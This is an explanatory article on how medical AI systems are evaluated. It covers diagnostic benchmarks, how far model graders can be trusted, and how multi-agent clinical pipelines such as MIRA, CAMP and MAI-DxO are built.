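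The patient model appears reliable. When the researchers rephrased questions, its answers stayed consistent in 99.4% of 622 pairs. They found no case of it revealing the diagnosis early in 933 conversations or in 880 attempts to extract it. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* has since adapted this pairing of physician and patient models to run entirely on local computers.

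Unlike SDBench, MIRA's environment doesn't invent missing test results. Kather's supplement to the MIRA paper (2026) includes a patient with cough, fever and breathlessness for whom MIRA ordered a chest scan and many blood tests. The scan showed pneumonia. The environment returned "N/A" for the D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out clots, because the hospital hadn't run it. The missing result suggests that the hospital's doctors weren't worried about a clot in the lungs, which is another of the eight conditions. The physicians in the study worked in the same environment, so the comparison with them is still fair, but such clues may raise both MIRA's and the physicians' accuracy.

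MIRA's diagnosis matched the one in the hospital record for 88.9% of the 574 patients. It missed two of the 148 appendicitis cases, but its accuracy was 77.6% for urinary tract infections and 72.4% for pneumonia. Four board-certified specialists and a second group of four residents and two specialists then worked through 311 of the same cases.

| Measure | MIRA | Four specialists | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
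| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Correct diagnosis in pancreatitis | 95.2% | 78.6% | 61.9% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of the hospital's blood tests ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Share of the hospital's imaging ordered | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA's ten-point lead over the specialists amounts to about 30 patients, too many to attribute to chance, but some of it probably reflects the interface. The table shows that the specialists skipped the physical examination in about one case in eight, which they would be unlikely to do with a feverish patient in front of them. The blood-test tool also has no ready-made panels, so users must select each value separately, which is tedious for a doctor who normally ticks one box for a full blood count but no trouble for a model. Thorough ordering is still part of the job, so it should count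 in MIRA's favor.

The researchers kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched their discharge diagnosis. This was reasonable, because they wanted cases that a doctor could solve with information from the first day. But it also excluded patients whom the hospital's doctors had initially misdiagnosed, who would benefit most from a second opinion.

Ferber and colleagues caution that the patient model's answers come from discharge summaries, so they are probably tidier than what a frightened person says in an emergency room. Although access to MIMIC-IV requires registration, the dataset may have been in the model's training data, and they suggest treating the results as a possible upper bound. They also note that the physicians worked in Germany, which has no separate specialty of emergency medicine. They call for prospective studies before anyone draws conclusions about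 real care.

They also tested some of MIRA's management decisions. In 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or a clot in the lungs, a modified version admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed. It also admitted nine of the 42 who could have gone home, six of them with clots. Unnecessary admissions are safer than missed ones, but they would strain a hospital with no free beds.

A physician who reviewed MIRA's 468 prescriptions for 56 patients found no severe drug interactions or allergy conflicts. With so few patients, the true rate of either could still be as high as about one in twenty. The most common error, found in 15 prescriptions, was the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

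The claim that MIRA's accuracy was stable across different kinds of patients is less convincing. Changing the patient's sex lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5). The difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing six such changes, but 80 cases per change are too few to rule out a meaningful drop.

### Whether having to ask still lowers scores

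Earlier studies found that models did much worse when they had to collect the findings themselves. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned MedQA questions into consultations in which one model plays the doctor, another plays the patient, and a third returns test results. A model's accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its score on the original questions. The consultations also remove the answer options, which accounts for some of the drop.

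Hager and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (2024). Their dataset, MIMIC-CDM, contains 2,400 real patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, gallbladder inflammation or diverticulitis. The same models diagnosed these patients once with all the findings provided and once by requesting each examination and test. When the models had to request findings, their average accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points, and they diagnosed only about half of the cases correctly. According to Ferber and colleagues, the study concluded that the models of the time were too unreliable to manage such cases on their own. All the models tested were from the Llama 2 generation of 2023, which is now very old.

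Newer systems do far better at this kind of task. MIRA's test includes the same four abdominal diseases as Hager's, and its researchers adapted Hager's method of preparing the data. MIRA diagnosed 98.6% of the appendicitis cases and 92.3% of the pancreatitis cases while requesting its own findings. The two tests used different patients, so the size of the improvement is approximate, but case selection is unlikely to explain most of it.

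*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) also reports good results in a harder setting, where patients can deteriorate while the model is working. The model managed four simulated emergencies from start to finish, using text, sound and images, and stabilized the patients. The study compared its performance with more than 14,000 runs by medical students, but four scenarios are too few to show how the model would handle an unfamiliar emergency.

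These results show that models have become better at consultations, but not how much accuracy they still lose by having to ask for findings. Comparing o3's scores on different benchmarks doesn't measure that loss either. The model scored higher on SDBench, at 78.6%, than on CPC-Bench, where it had the whole presentation from the start. But o3 could order the biopsy that confirmed the diagnosis on SDBench, while CPC-Bench stops before that result, and the two benchmarks grade answers differently. A fair test would use Hager and colleagues' method and give a late-2026 model the same cases with and without the full file. Such comparisons are scarce.

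Diagnostic accuracy also doesn't show which relevant questions a model failed to ask, as the gap between the two KlinikeBench scores suggests. Some of those omissions were probably harmless, but others might not be. A system that never asks the man with the murmur about penicillin allergy can still diagnose endocarditis correctly and then recommend a drug that could kill him.

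## How answers are graded and how far the graders can be trusted

The accuracy figures for these consultations all depend on a grader, which is usually another language model. Software could grade exam questions by comparing the chosen letter with the answer key. Free-text answers require more judgment, because a diagnosis may be too vague, slightly wrong, or correct under another name, and a page of good advice may include one dangerous suggestion.

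### Scoring a diagnosis

For top-1 and top-k accuracy, the grader only has to decide whether a diagnosis matches the reference. Other scales give credit for close answers. One is the Bond score, which doctors used to grade o1-preview's CPC answers from zero to five. Brodeur and colleagues counted a four or a five as "exact or very close", so the model's 88.6% on the 70 shared cases may include some answers that were close but not exact.

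On SDBench, o3 grades the final diagnosis from one to five using a rubric written by physicians. A score of four or five counts as correct. If the reference diagnosis for the man with the infected valve were "streptococcal endocarditis", the scale might work like this:

| Score | Meaning | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it | Streptococcal endocarditis |
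| 4 | Right disease, but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong; care would hardly change | Bacterial endocarditis |
| 3 | Right general category, but with a major error that would change the workup or outlook | Fungal endocarditis |
| 2 | Superficial resemblance only | Leaking heart valve |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Lymphoma |

"Bacterial endocarditis" is a near miss because it doesn't name the organism. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* uses a similar pair, "bacterial endocarditis" and endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*, as an example of two descriptions that can lead to identical treatment. So the judge would probably give the answer a four and pass it. A cardiologist might disagree, because doctors decide how many weeks of antibiotics to give based on the organism. If leaving out the organism would change the treatment, the answer should get a three and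 fail.

### Checking the judge with Cohen's kappa

Microsoft's in-house physicians checked the judge by grading 112 answers themselves, half from the most accurate version of the pipeline and half from the doctors in the study. The physicians agreed with the judge on 107 of the answers (95.5%).

Raw agreement can be misleading, though. If nearly every answer is correct, a grader who passes everything without reading it will agree with a careful one most of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

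κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave the same number of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The researchers report a κ of 0.70 for the pipeline's answers and 0.87 for the doctors'. They don't report how the five disagreements were divided, but only three for the pipeline and two for the doctors would produce both values. Working backward gives these counts:

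| | Pipeline's 56 answers | Doctors' 56 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and physicians both passed | 49 | 8 |
| Judge and physicians both failed | 4 | 46 |
| Disagreed | 3 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Chance agreement | about 82% | about 73% |
| κ | 0.70 | 0.87 |

If the judge was too strict in all three pipeline disagreements, the physicians passed 52 of the 56 answers and the judge passed 49. Two graders who passed answers at random at those rates would both pass an answer about 81% of the time (52/56 × 49/56) and both fail it about 1% of the time (4/56 × 7/56). Chance agreement is therefore 82.1%, so κ = (0.946 − 0.821) / (1 − 0.821) = 0.70.

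The judge agreed with the physicians almost equally often on both sets. κ is lower for the pipeline mainly because nearly all of its answers were correct, so more agreement is expected by chance. With one fewer disagreement, κ would have been 0.78. The same effect was stronger when two doctors graded o1-preview's test plans. They agreed on 113 of 132 plans (86%), but κ was only 0.28 because they rated almost all the plans highly.

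In four of the five SDBench disagreements, the judge failed an answer that the physicians considered correct, so its grades may slightly understate accuracy. But the physicians found only four or five wrong answers in the pipeline's set, too few to establish how often the judge would pass a wrong diagnosis from the pipeline.

### HealthBench and its physician-written criteria

Medical advice usually has no single right answer, so OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses a separate checklist to grade answers in each of its 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians for the project. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the checklists contain about 48,000 criteria in total. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and unsafe advice.

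A model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. The score for a case is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the maximum number of positive points available (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*). The overall score is the average across cases, limited to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the man with night sweats had asked a chatbot for advice before seeing his doctor. The criteria might give 10 points for urging him to see a doctor that day, 6 for asking about heart problems, 4 for plain language, and −8 for suggesting he take leftover antibiotics, which could spoil his blood cultures. A response that did all four would score 12 out of 20, or 60%. One that only told him to see a doctor that day would score 50%, even though it is safer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, gives no credit to a response that meets too few of its 30 criteria,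 so a thin answer earns nothing. But one dangerous suggestion still doesn't decide the score when criteria are simply counted.

OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the topic. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check of GPT-4.1 on 3,000 of the pairs and got 0.707.

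On this evidence, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. But the check covered only 34 general criteria used across many conversations. When *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. Grading those isn't easy for people either. In Hisada's study, two Japanese physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, with a κ of 0.51.

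### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench for clinicians' own questions, with a physician baseline (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). Its 525 tasks were chosen from 15,079 candidates (OpenMFM, 2026). For each task, one physician held the conversation and wrote the grading criteria, another reviewed them, and any ambiguities were settled in a final round. About a third of the tasks came from physicians deliberately trying to make the model fail.

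GPT-5.4 grades the responses. To discourage padding, the scoring subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while physicians scored 43.7. The physicians were specialists in the relevant field and had unlimited time and internet access, but no AI.

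The overall lead is a poor measure of clinical reasoning because it was largest in writing and documentation (64.1 to 32.1) and smaller in consultations about diagnosis and treatment (51.0 to 42.7). OpenMFM reports no significant difference on difficult tasks that weren't designed to make the model fail.

OpenAI built the benchmark and makes both the grader and the winning product. Its later *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a separate panel of physicians rated responses from the newer GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by physicians. So a preference for the model's answers doesn't depend entirely on a model judge, although OpenAI ran this comparison too.

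### How the MDIA pipeline's score changed with the grader

MDIA, a seven-step pipeline from the company TietAI, is a clear example of how scores can depend on the grader. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) ran several versions of the pipeline on all 525 HealthBench Professional tasks and had both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the answers.

| Version | What ran | GPT-5.4's grade | Gemini 2.5 Pro's grade |
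|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.41 | First step only | 57.8 | 67.4 |
| 1.0.50 | Full pipeline, average answer 4,383 characters | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| 1.0.53 | Full pipeline, average answer 2,789 characters | 62.7 | 65.9 |

Whether the full pipeline showed a clear improvement over the first step alone depended largely on the grader. It scored almost four points higher with GPT-5.4 as the grader, but the difference was only 0.3 points with Gemini. The developers also changed the search and citation instructions between the two versions, so neither figure isolates the effect of the extra steps.

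The graders also disagreed about the shorter answers in the last version. GPT-5.4 raised its score by 1.1 points, while Gemini lowered its score by 1.9. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate that shortening the answers reduced the length penalty by about 4.7 points. If so, GPT-5.4 must have given the shorter answers fewer points for content, and its total rose only because the penalty shrank.

The final version of MDIA scored 62.7, which is 3.7 points above the published score of ChatGPT for Clinicians. This gap is about 1.6 times the estimated standard error of MDIA's score, too little to rule out chance. The two systems might also rank differently with Gemini as the grader, but the developers couldn't test this because OpenAI hasn't published its product's individual answers.

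Scores also depended on how much of the conversation the pipeline saw. In 115 tasks, the clinician asks a follow-up question, but the standard test software passed on only the last message. The pipeline would then receive a request such as "give me a table" without the messages that showed what the table should be about. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate that restoring the earlier messages added about six points. The exact gain is uncertain because the two scores they give for the pipeline before this change match different versions of it.

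### Whether model judges favor their own company

Gemini's higher grades for MDIA, which runs on Gemini models, could reflect a bias toward its own model family or leniency toward all models. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tried to tell these explanations apart. He removed the second half of the last message in 50 HealthBench conversations, had four models answer, and asked judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI whether each response dealt appropriately with the missing information.

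After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, the judges still tended to favor models from their own company (p = 0.04), and the effect was large enough to change which model appeared safest. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a small experiment in which some messages were cut clumsily. Of the 33 shortened messages used in the human check, 24 ended mid-word and 14 could still be answered.

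The four judges approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 responses. Two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so whether the judges were too lenient depends partly on which clinician one trusts.

Changing the grader doesn't always change the results. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with o3 as the grader in a HealthBench comparison of three systems and reached the same conclusions. But both graders came from OpenAI, so the test couldn't reveal a preference for that company's models.

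A judge that passes a check on one set of answers may still grade another set poorly. In *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on cancer of the upper throat, the main judge agreed with physicians on 81.4% of criteria in one sample and 70.5% in another. In the second sample, it marked as met only about half of the criteria that physicians considered met.

A judge can also reach the same verdict as a clinician for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response about exercise in pregnancy that a clinician and a judge both called incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, whereas the judge marked the response down for not warning about conditions such as preeclampsia. Across all the cases that both clinician and judge considered incomplete, the reasons matched fully in only 24.6%.

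The judges in that study were relatively weak models. On the dataset that clinicians had labeled directly, they were barely better than chance at finding incomplete answers. Most of them had to identify what was missing without a clinician's list, which is harder than checking an answer against one. This is a good reason to keep physician-written criteria even when a model grades the answers.

Ordinary software can check the results of some tasks. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which models work in a simulated health record. Software verifies changes to the record, while rubrics cover reasoning and documentation. A case counts as a success only if every check passes.

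### Script concordance tests

None of these scores directly measures how well a model revises a judgment when given new information. Medical schools test this with the script concordance test. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the treatment, typically from −2 to +2. The score depends on how closely those ratings match an expert panel's (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*).

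In a question about the man with the murmur, the proposed diagnosis might be endocarditis, and the new finding might be that three sets of blood cultures, taken before any antibiotics, grew nothing. Suppose six of ten experts choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0. Under the usual scoring, −1 earns a full point because it was the most common answer, −2 earns half a point (3/6), 0 earns a sixth, and a positive rating earns nothing.

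In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 such questions. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that these came from ten datasets spanning several countries and specialties. Models often scored below senior residents, according to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*. Even reasoning models did much worse on these questions than on multiple-choice exams, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes their answers as systematically overconfident.

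On this kind of test, an overconfident model treats a small clue as decisive. According to ICT&health's *AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy found that models gave too much weight to trivial details, and that some training meant to make them more helpful made the problem worse. Consistent with this, o1-preview greatly overestimated the chance of a urinary tract infection after a positive test. The models in McCoy's study are now at least a year old, so the newest ones may do better.

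A model's score should also be compared with experts' scores, because even experts score well below 100. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 52 for students, 71 for residents and 77 for specialists on a 70-question test. The rise suggests that the test measures something doctors gain with experience. But the answer key is a panel's opinion, so a model that correctly disagreed with most of the panel would lose points.

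### How much experts disagree

In HealthBench's check of its grader, physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the items. Nearly all items had exactly two physician graders, and when the two disagree, a verdict can match only one of them. Even an ideal grader could therefore match only about 89% of the individual judgments (100 − 22.5/2). A claim of 95% agreement with individual physicians on these items would indicate an error.

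Removing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous (28.0%) than when they had marked it as free of uncertainty (13.2%). They did not disagree more often when the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4%). Benchmark designers could therefore prevent some disagreement by writing fuller cases, but missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation.

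The right answer can also depend on the country. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese emergency numbers, medicines and guidelines. On the criteria they changed, the judge's verdicts differed from those under a plain translation 17.7% of the time. When the judge graded the same material again, its verdicts differed 7.3% of the time. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly the same. Errors in individual verdicts may therefore affect comparisons between systems under the same grader less than they affect claims about how often a system is right.

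CPC cases have a firmer reference because a biopsy or laboratory test usually confirms the diagnosis, but pathologists disagree too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' readings agreed 75.3% of the time, but only 48% of the time when the cells were borderline abnormal. Psychiatry has no biopsy to confirm a diagnosis, and trials of the standard diagnostic criteria found that agreement between clinicians on major depression had a κ of only 0.28. Matching one psychiatrist's depression diagnoses 95% of the time would therefore mostly show that a model can imitate that psychiatrist.

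## How multi-step pipelines are built

A pipeline can change a base model's answer by making the model go over the same findings several times or from different angles. It can also give the model information or access it lacked, such as a medical article, an old blood result or permission to order a scan. For the man with the infected valve, calling the model again to argue against lymphoma would add no new facts, but searching his dental records would reveal the pulled tooth.

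Restructuring a model's reasoning into more steps can only help it use knowledge that it has but would otherwise overlook. If a model's training didn't cover the link between dental work and endocarditis, running five copies of the model won't supply it. Adding information, such as a blood culture result, can help even a much better model, because the model couldn't work out the result on its own.

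Researchers more often classify pipelines by their parts. Fan and colleagues use four classes: single agents with tools, groups of cooperating agents, systems that draw on outside knowledge, and systems that handle images as well as text. A single pipeline often combines several of the designs below.

### Role-playing panels and debate

In a role-playing panel, software sends the same case to a base model several times with different instructions, such as "answer as a cardiologist" or "answer as an oncologist". It then gives each role the others' answers, prompts it to revise its own, and merges the results. MedAgents, an early system from Yale, works this way.

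*MediHive* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a pipeline with no agent in charge. In its example, three agents read an exam question about an 83-year-old woman with pain in her lower left abdomen. They propose roles for themselves as gastroenterologist, geriatrician and surgeon. After reading the other proposals, each agent narrows its role to avoid overlap, so the gastroenterologist becomes a specialist in disorders of the colon and rectum.

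Each agent then works alone and posts an answer, its reasoning and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If agreement is below a threshold, for example 80%, the agents debate for a fixed number of rounds. At that threshold, one dissenter among three agents starts a debate, because two out of three is only 67%. An agent can challenge another's reasoning, defend its own or propose a compromise. Afterwards, all the agents reread the record and revise their answers, and a vote weighted by confidence determines the final answer.

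The confidence scores are a weak point because, as Wang and Yang note, they are the model's own ratings and not statistical probabilities. If two agents give the right answer with confidence 0.45 each and the third gives a wrong answer with confidence 0.95, the wrong answer wins by 0.95 to 0.90.

Wang and Yang also warn that a single model playing every part may blend the roles. Calling the model separately for each role keeps their notes apart, but all the roles still have the same training. Telling a model to answer as a cardiologist doesn't teach it any cardiology, although it may draw attention to a heart murmur. If two roles dismiss the murmur for the same bad reason, a third role that had been right will see two arguments in the debate for changing its answer.

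### Routing by difficulty

Many questions don't need a panel of agents. Wang and Yang describe MDAgents as a system that assigns medical expertise to agents, which work alone or together depending on how complex the question is. A question about the usual dose of a common drug might go to one agent, and the case of the man with night sweats and a new murmur to a group. This reduces the number of model calls and avoids debate on easy questions, where it might overturn a correct answer.

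Routing is difficult because the router has to classify a case before any agent has solved it. If it received only "tired for five weeks", it might classify the man's illness as routine and not send the case to the panel that could have asked about his heart.

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses hospital records to test CAMP, a pipeline that collects a first round of opinions and then routes each possible diagnosis separately. CAMP starts with a patient's notes and a list of candidate diagnoses, some true and some false. An "attending physician" agent accepts or rejects each candidate, then chooses three specialists to suit the patient and tells each one which findings to examine. For each candidate, every specialist votes to keep it, refuse it or stay neutral, and quotes evidence from the notes.

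With invented votes for the man with the murmur, the routing would work like this:

| Candidate | Cardiologist | Infection specialist | Blood specialist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocarditis | Keep | Keep | Neutral | Accepted, because the specialists who voted agree and outnumber the abstention |
| Lymphoma | Neutral | Neutral | Keep | The attending agent's first judgment stands, because most specialists abstained |
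| Tuberculosis | Neutral | Keep | Refuse | The attending agent weighs the arguments and decides |

The neutral vote seems sensible. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, an addiction specialist had to assess a narrowed neck artery, and a forced yes or no would have been little better than a guess. The attending agent can also side with a minority that has better evidence, which a simple vote count wouldn't allow.

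But one agent in CAMP makes the first judgment, chooses the specialists and settles their conflicts. If it judges the murmur to be old and harmless, it may not call a cardiologist. CAMP also never has to propose endocarditis itself, because the diagnosis is already on the list.

### Planners, executors and verifiers

Other pipelines work in stages. A planner breaks the task into steps, an executor carries them out, often with tools, and a verifier checks the results and sends faulty ones back. For the man with the murmur, the plan might be to list his medicines and allergies, order blood cultures, request a heart scan, interpret the results and propose an antibiotic. The verifier could then check the antibiotic against the allergy list.

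A long chain gives errors more chances to enter. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the failures are unrelated, and any one of them ruins the result, the whole chain succeeds only 77% of the time:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774

A verifier should help by repairing failures before they reach the next step. If it caught and fixed half of them, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the chain 88%. But verifiers also raise false alarms. If this one also made 3% of the correct steps wrong, each step would succeed about 94.7% of the time and the chain 76%, slightly less often than with no verifier. Because 95% of the steps were correct to begin with, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% would cancel the benefit.

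A verifier can also miss errors if it isn't independent of the pipeline's other components. If it runs on the same base model as the executor, it may accept the executor's mistake. If it checks the work only against the plan, it won't detect that the plan omits allergies. An ordinary program that compares each drug with a recorded allergy list doesn't rely on the model's judgment, but it works only if someone has recorded the allergy.

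The 77% figure best fits five-step pipelines in which later steps rely on earlier ones and never return to them, for example when a summary leaves out the tooth and all later calls see only the summary. It fits a panel less well, because a panel that asks the man a useless question can ask a better one in the next round, so not all of its errors carry forward.

### Retrieval and tools

Dr. CaBot, the CPC-Bench team's pipeline, searches for relevant material before it answers. *More Robust Medical Diagnoses*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the steps. The software first turns the case description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the software uses the embedding to find two published CPC cases that resemble the new one. OpenAI's o3 reads all three cases and writes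 up to 25 search queries, which the software uses to find abstracts of medical articles. Finally, o3 uses the cases and abstracts to write a diagnosis and its reasoning.

Retrieval can supply facts that the base model never learned, including research published after its training, but it can also mislead the model. If a description of the man mentioned only tiredness, sweats and weight loss, it might match two lymphoma cases, and o3 would then start with two detailed examples of the wrong disease. Because o3 writes the queries, the abstracts will mostly concern diseases it already suspects, although 25 queries are enough to include some unlikely ones. The library also has to exclude the test case, or the search could return the answer.

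Tools let a model act as well as read, as MIRA does when it orders a test or prescribes a drug. In an imaging example from Fan and colleagues, an agent calls a separate program to find or outline a lesion, then looks up the patient's record and the relevant guidelines. The specialized program may detect something in the scan that the language model would miss.

Each tool also adds ways for the pipeline to fail. The model can choose the wrong tool, enter the wrong patient's details or misread the output. Final accuracy doesn't show which of these errors happened. Fan and colleagues found that studies assessed tool selection and recovery from errors less consistently than accuracy.

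### Repeated sampling and voting

The simplest pipeline runs a model several times on the same question and takes the most common answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question three times, each answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. All three answers are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three answers are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

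Repeated calls to one model usually fall between these extremes, because some cases are harder for it than others. A model might answer correctly 90% of the time on three quarters of the cases but only 10% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. A majority vote among three runs would raise its accuracy to 97.2% on the easier cases and lower it to 2.8% on the harder ones, or 73.6% overall.

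More votes can't raise accuracy above 75%. A large vote returns the model's most common answer, which is wrong in the quarter of cases where a doctor would most want a second opinion.

The correct answer can win a vote a little more easily in open-ended diagnosis. If the wrong runs are split among lymphoma, tuberculosis and lupus, the correct diagnosis of endocarditis can win with well under half the votes. But the software has to recognize that "bacterial endocarditis" and "infected heart valve" are votes for the same disease.

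Lu and colleagues compared CAMP with several simpler methods, including two kinds of voting, on 2,000 records from Beth Israel Deaconess. Each method had to pick the true diagnoses from a list. The scores below are macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Base model | One call | Vote among ten sampled answers | Vote among several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 78.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
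| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.2 |

The vote among ten answers made almost no difference. This is unsurprising, since Lu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between runs, to zero for all calls. The ten answers would therefore have been nearly identical, including their errors.

The agents in the last column had identical prompts and the same temperature setting, so they should have agreed almost every time too. Yet the score rose by seven points for Llama and fell by two or three for the other models. Some other difference from the single call, perhaps in the wording of the prompt, probably had more effect than the voting. The results also depend on the choice of measure. For Gemma, the agents' vote lowered the F1 score but raised the share of patients with an exactly correct set of diagnoses from 50% to 58%.

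In the same experiment, a panel design helped one model and harmed another. A MedAgents-style panel with fixed specialties raised Llama's share of exactly correct sets from 44% to 57%, but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 60% to 47%. Adding a critic to challenge the first answer had almost the same effect on both models. All three models in the table are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current flagship models.

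### The five roles of MAI-DxO

Microsoft's MAI-DxO combines a panel, a critic, cost control and, in one version, repeated runs. A single language model plays all five roles on the panel. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* includes some of the panel's notes on the 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, which show what each role contributed before the first blood tests.

| Role | Task | In the woman's case |
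|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Rank the three likeliest diagnoses and revise their probabilities after each finding | The list ran IgG4-related disease, Erdheim-Chester disease, lymphoma |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Pick up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses | Added general blood tests and markers of inflammation to the IgG4 test |
| Dr. Challenger | Look for contrary evidence and for tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis | Noted that bone involvement would favor Erdheim-Chester disease |
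| Dr. Stewardship | Suggest cheaper equivalents and veto expensive tests that would reveal little | Approved the tests as inexpensive |
| Dr. Checklist | Check silently that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent | Left no visible note |

After this exchange, which Microsoft calls a "Chain of Debate", the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, the three actions the benchmark allows. It can give a diagnosis only if its certainty is above a threshold. If it asks questions or orders tests instead, the gatekeeper's reply starts another round, so a finding in one round can change what the panel does in the next. Dr. Challenger's remark about bones seems to have influenced the next round's orders, which included X-rays of the woman's legs.

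Dr. Hypothesis has instructions to update its probabilities in a Bayesian manner, which means multiplying each disease's earlier probability by the probability of the new finding in patients with that disease, then rescaling the results to total 100%. Suppose the panel had given IgG4-related disease 50%, Erdheim-Chester disease 30% and lymphoma 20%, and a test then shows a normal IgG4 level. If that result occurs in 30% of patients with IgG4-related disease and 90% of patients with either of the others, multiplying gives 15%, 27% and 18%. Dividing each by their sum, 60%, gives new probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%.

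These numbers are invented, but they produce the order that the panel adopted after the normal result: Erdheim-Chester disease, then lymphoma, then IgG4-related disease. A language model can write plausible probabilities without doing this calculation, so the instruction doesn't guarantee that its probabilities are sound.

The notes also show that a role can enforce a rule too loosely. Dr. Stewardship confirmed that the panel was ordering no more than three tests. But one of the three orders combined a blood count with a metabolic panel, and another combined two markers of inflammation, so the total was five tests. This did little harm here because the tests were cheap and the benchmark's cost estimate can charge for each part of a combined order. Ordinary code would more reliably enforce a limit that matters for safety.

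Microsoft's researchers switched parts of the system on and off to make five versions:

- **Instant answer:** the panel gives a diagnosis from the opening description alone.
- **Questions only:** it can question the patient but can't order tests.
- **Budgeted:** a separate model call estimates the price of each proposed test and the total so far, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing the estimates.
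- **Unconstrained:** the full panel works without a budget or cost tracking.
- **Ensemble:** several unconstrained panels work on the case independently, and another panel chooses the best of their diagnoses.

The five roles restructure the base model's reasoning, while the budget tracker gives the panel new information in the form of price estimates. Without the tracker, a base model has to rely on what it learned in training about test prices.

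The ensemble can do better than a majority vote because it can choose a correct answer that only one panel reached. If three independent runs are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, while a perfect chooser would be right 97.3% of the time, whenever at least one run is right. The ensemble's chooser is another panel built on the same model, so it may choose the same plausible mistake as the other panels. But each panel asks its own questions and orders its own tests, so their errors may overlap less than those of repeated runs on one fixed case file.

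Running the model costs about 15 cents per case, so the extra model calls add little expense, but the extra tests add more. The benchmark charges the ensemble for every test that any of its panels orders, counting duplicates once, and a real patient would have to undergo all of them.

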